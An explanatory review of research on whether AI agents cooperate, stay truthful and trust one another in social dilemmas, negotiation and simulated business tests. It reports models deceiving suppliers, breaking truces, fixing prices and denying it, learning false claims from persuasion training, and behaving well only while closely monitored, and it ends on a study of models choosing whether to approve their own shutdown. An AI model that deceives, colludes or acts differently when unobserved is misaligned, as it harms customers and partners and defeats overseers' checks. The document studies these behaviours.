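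Most social drives depend on information that independent agents do not normally share. Mohamed and colleagues showed that agents can do without one another's rewards, but their agents still received one another's observations and actions during training. When the agents could see only part of the map, the inequity-averse ones, which had divided the work evenly, stopped cooperating because their estimates of future earnings reflected inequalities that did not exist. Agents with a general concern for others kept cooperating. Agents that judge others by themselves can also misjudge what others want. In one test, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, but none of the drives led the group to give those two more apples.

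In a scheme designed by Altmann and colleagues, agents tell one another how well they are doing. An agent that is doing well reports its reward, and its neighbours reply with how far their own averages differ from it. The agents then adjust the rewards they learn from, so that in the prisoner's dilemma a lone defector learns from a reward of 0 and its victim from a reward of 3. This makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other agent does, and there are no weights to tune. But the scheme works only if agents report truthfully, and it replaces the incentive to defect with an incentive to lie about rewards. A false reply can impose an undeserved penalty on an honest agent.

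An agent that cares about others can keep cooperating even in a round it knows is the last. So can an agent that dislikes being ahead, if it expects its partner to cooperate. But a learner that has come to reciprocate for purely selfish reasons, and never sees the round number, will also keep reciprocating to the end out of habit, so its last move will look the same as that of an agent with a social drive.

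## Do language models cooperate from disposition or from calculation?

A language model learns from human writing before it plays any game, so it may have habits of cooperation that nobody designed a reward to produce. It may also work out from the stated payoffs whether cooperating is worthwhile. When defecting has the higher payoff, a model that cooperates out of habit should be more likely to keep cooperating than one that calculates.

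### How a model could pick up social habits

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in books, web pages and conversations. To predict how a character treats a friend who has kept a promise, or a partner who has cheated, it has to learn patterns in how people behave, including gratitude and retaliation. But the training text also includes swindlers and textbook arguments for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so this stage gives a model many possible dispositions.

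The developer then trains the model to give the kinds of answers that people, or another model following written principles, prefer when comparing two answers to the same request. If they prefer considerate answers, the model may become more considerate in situations the comparisons didn't cover. Tennant and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, point out that values learned this way are implicit and opaque, because they aren't stated in the comparisons. This training can also change the model's moral choices in ways nobody intended. Affonso cites experiments in which it amplified biases in moral decisions, including a preference for inaction far stronger than people's.

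Many models are also trained on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. The reward for a correct result has nothing to do with other people, but it may strengthen a habit of looking for the highest-scoring option, which in a social dilemma is to defect.

### Twenty-five models in the same games

If social habits came only from human text, models from different developers should cooperate about equally, because their training texts overlap heavily. Affonso tested this with 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and social dilemmas. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the rules, the full history of play and the number of rounds. It labelled the options with arbitrary letters in random order. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected,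 that player got 5 and the other got 0.

The models had similar success rates at coordinating, between 62% and 85%. But their cooperation rates, measured in ten games, ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas.

Affonso's best predictor of how often a model cooperated was its developer, though it was not a very good one. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, but its two smaller ones did so only about 40% of the time, and the rates for OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Based on the 25 published rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models. Sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average.

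The models also faced different partners. Nine larger models met only fixed strategies, such as tit for tat and constant defection, and played each combination once. The other sixteen, mostly smaller, also played one another, and many of those partners defected. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had met partners as cooperative as Opus's and responded to them as it did to its own, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 points higher, nearly half the gap between the two models. But the models caused some of this difference in partners themselves, because several of the fixed strategies return cooperation.

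The table gives the percentage of rounds in which selected models cooperated.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
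| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Most of the cooperative models reciprocated. Affonso compares Google's Gemini 3 models with grim trigger, because they hardly ever cooperated after a defection. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either, and these rates do not show whether the models resumed cooperating once their partner did, as tit-for-tat would and grim trigger would not. An early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), found that GPT-4 was unforgiving and mostly defected, especially after its partner had defected once. Unusually, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%).

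A general concern for others should appear in other games too. Trust varied across models as widely as cooperation did, and GPT-5 Nano was lowest on both. But models that cooperated more did not ask for less when bargaining over money.

### What they did in the last round

Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56% to 59% of last rounds. These averages include games against partners that always defected, so the change from round 9 to round 10 is more informative. Opus 4.6's cooperation rate did not drop between those rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and never in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation looks instrumental.

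Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake and notes that their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit to the end. But he accepts that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to these games.

A later experiment makes it less likely that the models misunderstood the payoffs. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Two cooperators got 5 points each and two defectors got 3 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2. The models also received the partner's reputation and, after each round, a picture of its facial expression. To check that the models understood payoffs, the researchers added a "harmony game", in which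 cooperating always earns more points. All three models cooperated every time in this game, whereas models from the previous generation had done so only about 60% of the time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the three models cooperated at similar overall rates, between 52% and 57%. They cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. But in the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. An overall cooperation rate therefore poorly predicts what an agent will do when its partner can no longer respond.

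In the last round, defecting earns 7 points and cooperating earns 5, and no later round remains. Recognising this takes only the first step of backward induction, which Claude could probably manage, given how well it read the payoffs in the harmony game. Its choice to cooperate is therefore good evidence that it was doing something other than maximising points, though that could be a fixed habit of returning cooperation rather than concern for the partner. De Melo and colleagues did not vary how many points Claude gave up by cooperating, so the strength of the disposition is unknown.

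Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if its generous partner also had a good reputation. Affonso found no last-round cooperation from Gemini, although the version may have been different. A player interested only in points would ignore reputation in the last round, because defecting then earns more points against any partner. The same family of models can look purely instrumental in one experiment and not in another.

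### New versions, new dispositions

Affonso reports that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, the largest swing in the study. These figures compare the smallest model tested in each family, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. The Nano line did not exist at the start, so part of the fall may come from comparing models of different sizes. Results within a single line are more mixed.

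| Line | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Mini** | 50.3% (GPT-4o), 38.5% (GPT-4.1), 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| **OpenAI, Nano** | 15.1% (GPT-4.1), 1.5% (GPT-5) |
| **OpenAI, larger models** | 53.7% (GPT-4.1), 23.0% (GPT-5.3), 48.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| **Google, Flash** | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0), 28.5% (2.5), 56.8% (3) |
| **Google, Pro** | 56.2% (Gemini 3), 35.7% (3.1) |
| **Anthropic, Opus** | 70.4% (Claude Opus 4.5), 71.5% (4.6) |

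OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while cooperation in its larger models fell and then recovered. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, but its Pro model became less cooperative in a single update. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell eightfold and defection nearly doubled, from about 50% to 94%. Affonso overstates this change in warning that a company replacing the older model with the newer one would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The change would still be serious for a company that had chosen the older model as a reliable negotiator.

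These swings are hard to explain by the human text models train on alone, because that text changes little between versions. They fit the idea that later training sets how much a model cooperates, though developers also change many other things.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might make them better at spotting the selfish option. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a public-goods game with seven copies of the same model and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and then decided how much to contribute to that group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to its giver. In one of the groups, members could sanction each other by paying one token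 to give another member one token or take away three.

Free-riders in the table are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer. An asterisk marks a result from a single run.

| Player | Average contribution | Free-riders | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People, in an earlier study** | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| **Llama 3.3** | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
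| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning*** | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| **o1-preview*** | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

The last four rows are reasoning models from OpenAI. None of the four conventional models free-rode, but most o1-mini agents did, and cooperation among them eventually collapsed. Every language model also rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so it benefits contributors without making a free-rider any worse off.

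The prompts stated no goal, but o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would "maximize my own payoff", while Llama wrote of maximising the project's earnings. A model needs a goal before it can calculate the best move, and if the prompt doesn't supply one, the choice of goal is itself a disposition. In this sense, o1-mini free-rode from disposition as well as calculation.

The study does not show that reasoning makes models selfish in general. o1 and o3-mini date from 2024 and early 2025 and differ from the conventional models in more than their reasoning. When o3-mini reasoned more, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, though free-riding was also most common at the highest reasoning setting.

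Affonso's study offers a cleaner comparison because it tested two models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with it and 39.8% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it. The newer reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated with generous partners 91% of the time, compared with 74% for their predecessors. Reasoning may help a model work out that steady cooperation benefits it, and also when it no longer does, as GPT-5.2's last rounds suggest.

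### A comparison with human groups

Language models can match the average human cooperation rate while behaving quite differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) therefore compares how cooperation develops over time in models and in humans. It tests twelve open models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, in five kinds of experiment with published human results. None is a frontier model, so the findings may not apply to the larger models above.

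In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people's average cooperation rates mostly fall between 20% and 50%. None of the twelve models fell in that range. Two cooperated in 7% of rounds or fewer, and the other ten in 73% or more. In the public-goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data began much as people do, by contributing about half of what they had. People then reduce their contributions, typically to about 15% by the tenth round, but only one of the eleven models contributed less over time. Seven contributed more, and three did not change.

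In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the threat of punishment raised students' contributions. Under closely similar rules, it significantly lowered language models' final contributions in four of the nine cases that Bin Tareaf could compare, by as much as 53% of the amount an agent could contribute. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, and did not change in the two that never punished.

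Bin Tareaf ran the game both with and without punishment, so the option to punish probably caused the decline, but the link with spending is only a correlation across eleven models. Several models also gave nearly everything when punishment was unavailable, so there was little free-riding to correct and cooperation had much more room to fall than to rise. Even so, a designer who lets agents punish because punishment works for people could make cooperation worse.

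### Why the studies disagree

The goal in the prompt explains some of the disagreement. Tewolde and colleagues gave every model a selfish goal, and Affonso did not compare goals. Bin Tareaf did, and found that Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round by default and in none when given a self-interested persona.

How the game is described also affects behaviour. Bin Tareaf changed what the models were told, for example by labelling the actions as acting fairly and exploiting, or by telling them to reason step by step. Such changes significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and the instruction to reason reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points. Even presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 in Llama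 3.1. Affonso's random ordering averages out such order effects, but researchers who use a fixed order could mistake them for a disposition.

Size does not have a consistent effect either, even within one family.

| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Final contribution to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 0% | 100% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 85% | 50% |
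| **Qwen3-32B** | 95% | 0% |

The smallest model never cooperated in the game with one partner but gave everything in the group game, and the largest did almost the reverse. These models had not learned a general disposition to cooperate, and a researcher who used only one of the games would draw the wrong conclusion about either model.

A model may also recognise a famous experiment and reproduce its usual result. To detect this, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the usual result was no longer the profitable one. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating paid more in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of ten models showed this pattern.

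He found something similar in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the split. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but here it gave the second player 40 points, so the second player should have refused any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models did so consistently, and it was the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30, near the point where people usually refuse in the ordinary game, but accepted 33 and 37. Some models could name the experiment when asked, but this did not predict how they behaved.

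These results complicate the last-round test, because defection in the last round can come from memory of how such games usually end as well as from calculation. Researchers can separate the two by including a version in which defecting brings no advantage, such as the harmony game used with de Melo's models.

### Training a disposition in

Instead of relying on whatever a model picked up, developers can train it to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues did this with a reward that combines the points from a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a moral judgement of each action:

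reward = points + *α* × moral judgement

where *α* sets how much the judgement counts. They drew the judgements from two ethical traditions: deontology, which judges whether an action follows a rule, and utilitarianism, which judges its consequences for everyone.

These traditions can lead to very different agents. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the first section, and a deontological judgement subtracts *α* for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. Against a steady cooperator, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *α* by defecting, so it cooperates if *α* is more than 1. Against a constant defector, the penalty doesn't apply, so the agent defects. A utilitarian judgement, such as one based on the pair's total points, works like a reward for the partner's payoff. With enough weight on it, the agent always cooperates, even with a partner that exploits it.

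A trained disposition is useful only if it carries over to situations outside training. Tennant and colleagues found that it carried over to other games, but *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these were too similar to the training game to prove much. The Qwen3 models support this objection, since their cooperation in one social dilemma did not predict their cooperation in another.

Developers can also train a model on examples of good choices. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained a "rational" and a "moral" agent this way and tested them in prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves first. The moral agent followed the same strategy in three of the four games but a different one in the fourth, where one-sided defection produced 100 points in total and mutual cooperation only 90. The agent therefore seems to have learned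 something about payoffs, and not just to choose whichever move looks cooperative.

Another approach rewards the model's reasoning. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), a second model scores the written justification for each move, partly on whether it supports that move. This could teach the model principles that apply beyond one game, but it could also teach it to write justifications that score well. The researchers had not checked the scores against human moral judgements.

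Training can remove a cooperative disposition as well as add one. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from several families in social dilemmas, and the models consistently became greedy. Rewarding them for their own points overrode any cooperative habits they had from human text or earlier training. Developers who train agents to earn money in a market could unintentionally produce the same result.

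The same researchers then used Advantage Alignment, a method related to LOLA that accounts for how an agent's actions affect its partner's. Models trained this way cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors, and resisted even agents trained specifically to exploit them. This is stronger evidence of resistance to exploitation than good results against fixed strategies, because these opponents could search for weaknesses. But like other reciprocity learned from self-interest, this behavior doesn't protect partners too weak to retaliate. A moral reward could protect them if its effect carried over to new situations.

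## Do AI agents stay truthful, and trust one another, when deceit pays?

Agents that sell things or negotiate choose whether to cooperate, and they also make claims and promises. The investment game from the first section shows how truthfulness, promise-keeping and trust differ. The partner is truthful if it tells the investor what it believes about the business. It keeps a promise if it says it will split the returns and later does. The investor trusts the partner by adding the $4 without any guarantee.

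An agent can have one of these qualities without the others. A partner may sincerely promise to share, then change its mind when the $20 arrives. Another may say nothing false, make no promises and keep all the money. An agent's truthfulness lets others use information they cannot check, and its promise-keeping lets them plan around what it will do later. Trust saves the effort of checking, but it benefits the trusting agent only if others are honest often enough.

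### Training a model on whatever persuades

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less truthful when they learn from an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. The models wrote competing versions of each message, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred and why. The researchers then trained each model on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

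GPT-4o compared the messages with the original texts and flagged false claims. The table gives the results for the variant with comments.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
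| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the untrained model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material. The trained model advertised its "soft and flexible silicone", although silicone was not in the product description. A trained model also reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78.

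El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which look dramatic because false claims were rare to begin with. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing false claims rose by 188.6%, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. In their summary, they also combine figures from different training runs. They report a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7% in the run with that gain. For elections, they pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, although Llama's own rise was 26.2%.

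The false claims can explain only a small part of the models' success. Llama's win rate in sales rose by almost six percentage points, while the share of pitches with false claims rose by about a third of a point. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, those pitches would explain very little of the improvement, unless GPT-4o missed many falsehoods. On social media, Llama won more often while making fewer false claims. Deceit was therefore mostly a side effect of learning to persuade, and not necessary for it.

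Nothing in the training discouraged this side effect. An animal that loses by responding to false signals can learn to ignore them, but the simulated customers chose between pitches on the words alone. They never received the watch case, so they never found out what it was made of. People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its persuasiveness was not limited to simulated customers.

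### Broken promises in a hierarchy

People who work together repeatedly can find out whether someone kept a promise. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put five agents in a 20-round public-goods game and told them to maximise their own earnings. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and every token it contributed returned 0.32 tokens to each member of the group. The agents could send public and private messages.

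In many versions, one agent was the manager and saw what each agent had contributed, while the others saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to ten tokens on punishment and up to ten on rewards. Each punishment token took three tokens from another agent, and each reward token gave another agent three. In versions with elections, the agents chose a manager every five rounds. The researchers counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from the promised amount by more than five tokens or by more than 25%.

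Promises helped the agents cooperate even when no manager enforced them. Agents contributed something in 59% of cases without communication and in 92% with public messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doubled its average contribution from 10 tokens to 20. Because the messages were not binding, they could help only if agents usually meant what they said.

Across all the experiments, Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises, roughly ten times the rate of any other model. Grok 3 was fairly honest, breaking 0.9% of its promises, but it often free-rode, contributing in only 16% of rounds when there was no manager or messages. Under a manager, Grok always contributed, and punishment raised Qwen's rate of contributing from zero to between 56% and 76%. But Qwen still broke between 13% and 33% of its promises.

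The researchers also varied who knew about punishments. In one version everyone saw them, along with the manager's reasons. In another, the punished agent saw only that it had lost tokens, and the others saw nothing.

| Model | Broken promises when everyone saw punishments | Broken promises when punishments were anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3** | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.0% | 2.0% |
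| **GPT-4o** | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| **Grok 3** | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| **Qwen Plus** | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that honesty in most of these models is a response to the rules, not a fixed trait. The table is weak evidence for this because each figure comes from at most five games and 500 public promises in total, so Claude's 2% represents at most ten broken promises. Results also varied greatly between repetitions of the same set-up. Without a manager or messages, Gemini contributed in 96% of cases in one experiment and 55.5% in another.

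The manager saw every contribution in both versions, so anonymity did not change an agent's chance of being caught lying. However, anonymous agents knew less about how the manager punished others, which may have made punishment seem less likely.

Private deals were much less reliable than public promises. Without a salary for the manager, only Claude and Qwen agents made deals to exchange votes for rewards. When the manager received five tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents did too, but GPT-4o agents never did. The agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from offer to outcome. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. An agent's record of public promises may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will keep a promise that only one other agent has heard.

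### Agents that run a simulated shop

More capable models have faced stronger temptations in Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* description, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, choosing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. TechFeed reports that each agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. A run can involve 6,000 messages, which gives the agent many chances to lie for money.

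Claude Opus 4.6 used a false claim to get a 40% discount from a supplier, according to Claude World. It told the supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month and bought from nobody else. It had actually bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. The supplier could not see the agent's other orders, and the agent had little to lose by damaging a relationship it was about to end.

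Later versions did not become steadily more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no instance of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.8 also earned less. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned. Fable 5 had told a supplier that a competing distributor was "quoting lower" when there was no such quote.

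In the Arena version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade, send money and make agreements with one another. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of a section of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes a prompt containing a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. In a July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The agents could report one another to management, but their reports changed nothing.

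It is not clear that breaking truces paid. The record balance of $11,182 that TechRepublic links to Opus 5's broken agreements was, according to TechFeed, its average when it ran the business alone, with no rivals. In the Arena, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Kimi K3, which broke the fewest truces, had only about $3,200. A single round among three models of different ability cannot show how much any of them gained or lost by breaking truces.

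Keeping promises can also harm people outside the agreement. Sellers that fix prices rely on one another not to undercut them, and customers pay more if they succeed. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its rivals while also steering them to expensive suppliers, and later denied doing so. A designer therefore cannot judge whether agents are honest with customers by how well they keep their word to one another.

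### Can developers make honesty last?

Developers can tell a model not to lie, write honesty into the principles that guide its training, or reward truthful answers. An instruction alone is weak protection. El and Zou told their models not to lie, but false claims still increased in ten of the twelve comparisons across both training methods. Training on the audience's choices changed the models themselves, while the instruction was only part of the prompt. These models were small, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

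Honesty in one setting may not carry over to another. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced days before the reports of Opus 5's conduct in the Arena that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because a model may answer users truthfully in ordinary conversations but invent a rival quote when its only stated goal is a larger bank balance.

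Why a model is honest affects how long its honesty is likely to last. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 seemed to avoid deception because it feared the consequences, whereas the earlier Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. A model's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of what determines its choices, but if Opus 4.8 was honest only because it feared the consequences, it might lie once it was confident that nobody would find out.

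Honest models may also lose customers if they earn less. A company that chose agents by their profits would have preferred Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 if their lies brought in more money. The drop in Opus 4.8's earnings does not prove that lying was more profitable, because its score also fell on a separate test, Blueprint-Bench 2. But the simulated suppliers rewarded at least some lies, and an honest agent has to earn that money in other ways.

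A developer could also train a model to admit wrongdoing. Suppose a successful lie earns the model 10 points of reward, admitting the lie forfeits all 10, and examiners catch one unadmitted lie in five. The model then keeps 8 points on average by hiding a lie, so it learns to hide them. If the developer instead rewards the admission separately and leaves the 10 points alone, the model does better by admitting the lie. But lying still earns reward, so this training would make lies easier to find without making them less common. To make them less common, the developer has to stop rewarding them. In El and Zou's sales task, for example, a checker could compare each winning pitch with the product description and discard the false ones before training.

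### When an agent should stop checking

An agent that is unsure of its partner's honesty can check the partner's actions, but checking takes time and effort. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) modelled an agent that saves some of this effort. It starts by playing tit for tat, checking its partner's move every round. Once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the agent keeps cooperating and checks only at random, on average one round in four. If a check reveals a defection, the agent returns to tit for tat permanently.

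Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as a reduction in how often an agent checks its partner's behavior. An observer can measure this without knowing the agent's internal state, and can distinguish it from cooperation. For example, a tit-for-tat player may cooperate in every round without trusting its partner, because it still checks each of its partner's moves.

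The exchange of gifts shows how much an agent saves by checking less often. Suppose that each gift gives the receiver the usual 2 points and takes 1 from the giver, that each check takes 0.25 points from the player who makes it, and that dealings last 50 rounds. Two tit-for-tat players, who check every round, each earn 0.75 points per round, or 37.5 in all. Two trusting players earn the same in the first three rounds but then check only a quarter as often, so each earns 46.3 in all.

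A partner could exploit this by cooperating for three rounds and then always defecting. If *m* rounds remain when trust begins and the agent checks with probability *p*, the betrayer can expect to exploit it for

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*)/*p* rounds

With *m* = 47 and *p* = 1/4, that is about four rounds. The table shows what happens if the agent checks less often.

| Chance of a check once trust begins | Total for each of two trusting players | Total for a betrayer with a trusting partner |
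|---|---|---|
| **1 in 4** | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| **1 in 25** | 48.8 | 44.9 |
| **1 in 100** | 49.1 | 77.5 |

Trusting players gain only slightly by checking less often, but betraying them becomes much more rewarding. With these numbers, betraying a trusting player earns more than cooperating with it only when checks happen less than about once every 29 rounds. Occasional checks are therefore enough to deter a player that tries only to maximize its own total.

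Even if some partners are betrayers anyway, trust can be better than constant checking. An agent that checks one round in four saves about 8.8 points with a loyal partner. With a betrayer, it suffers three more rounds of exploitation than a tit-for-tat player but skips three checks, so it loses 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 points more. If *h* is the share of partners that are loyal, trust is better on average when

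8.8*h* > 2.25(1 − *h*), or *h* > 0.2

Trust pays in this example if more than about one partner in five is loyal.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players in which this strategy competed with tit for tat, unconditional cooperation, constant defection and the betrayer's strategy. Players tended to copy those that did better. Three conditions determined whether trust succeeded.

- **Cost of checking:** The trusting strategy was the most common when a check cost up to about 0.3 points. If checks were free, tit for tat did about as well. If they were very expensive, constant defection became the most common strategy, because even a trusting player has to check at the start.
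- **Length of dealings:** Longer dealings favoured trust, since they gave players more time to recover the cost of establishing it.
- **Stakes:** When dealings lasted about 20 rounds and the stakes were extremely high, betrayers took over. Skipping a check saved no more than before, but a single betrayal did far more damage.

Letting players trust one another increased cooperation under most conditions. It reduced cooperation when checks were easy to make but trusting players rarely made them, because betrayers then exploited players that could have protected themselves by checking.

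Trust also helps when agents make mistakes. Perret and colleagues found that the trusting strategy increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma the most when each player made the wrong move in 2 to 3% of rounds. A trusting player does not retaliate for mistakes in rounds it does not check, whereas one mistake between two tit-for-tat players can lead to repeated retaliation. There is some evidence that people behave similarly. In an experiment cited by Perret and colleagues, investors who had to pay to see what their partners had done looked less often than when the information was free, and less often in later rounds than in earlier ones.

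### Whether checking can replace honesty

An agent can trust without a social drive, because the strategy requires only counting past moves and checking at random. A person might act in much the same way out of confidence in a partner, but a designer can give an artificial agent the rule directly. The partner does not need a social drive either, as long as occasional checks make betrayal unprofitable.

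Checking can replace truthfulness when it is easy, comes early enough and has consequences. A buyer could compare a sales pitch with the product's specifications before paying. But a supplier usually cannot check whether a customer has a lower quote from someone else, and complaining to managers who do nothing will not deter a rival from breaking a truce. In a high-stakes deal, a check may reveal a betrayal too late.

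Even where checking works, honest partners make it less necessary. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by checking a report and 10 by acting on a false one. If one report in five is false, an agent that accepts every report unchecked loses 2 points per report on average, so it should check them all and lose only 1. If one report in a hundred is false, it loses an average of only 0.1 by accepting them all. A partner's reliable disposition to tell the truth would therefore save the receiver 0.9 points per report compared with checking every one.

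A good record does not prove that an agent is trustworthy. Perret and colleagues model an agent that cooperates until its partner trusts it, then betrays the partner. They compare it to an AI system that behaves well while its developers monitor it closely and pursues other goals once they monitor it less. The model assumes that the betrayer knows exactly when its partner will start to trust it, which is the worst case for the partner. Developers can make this strategy riskier by keeping the timing of their checks secret and never stopping them altogether.

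## Do AI agents favour agents like themselves?

An agent that trusts a partner because of the partner's past moves has to know it is still dealing with the same partner. An animal has one body, so other animals can learn to recognise it. But a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, have two copies continue the same conversation separately, or retrain a model and keep its name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that there is no reliable way to tell one agent from thousands with the same structure.

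### What counts as the same agent

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that chatbot users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model or the hardware. On this view, two conversations with the same model involve two agents, while someone who identifies an agent with its parameters would count only one.

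A model's concept of itself can affect how it treats its copies. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. The statements expressed no preferences or intentions. The researchers then gave the models hypothetical choices, including whether to approve a plan to shut them down and give their work to another system. The table shows average percentages.

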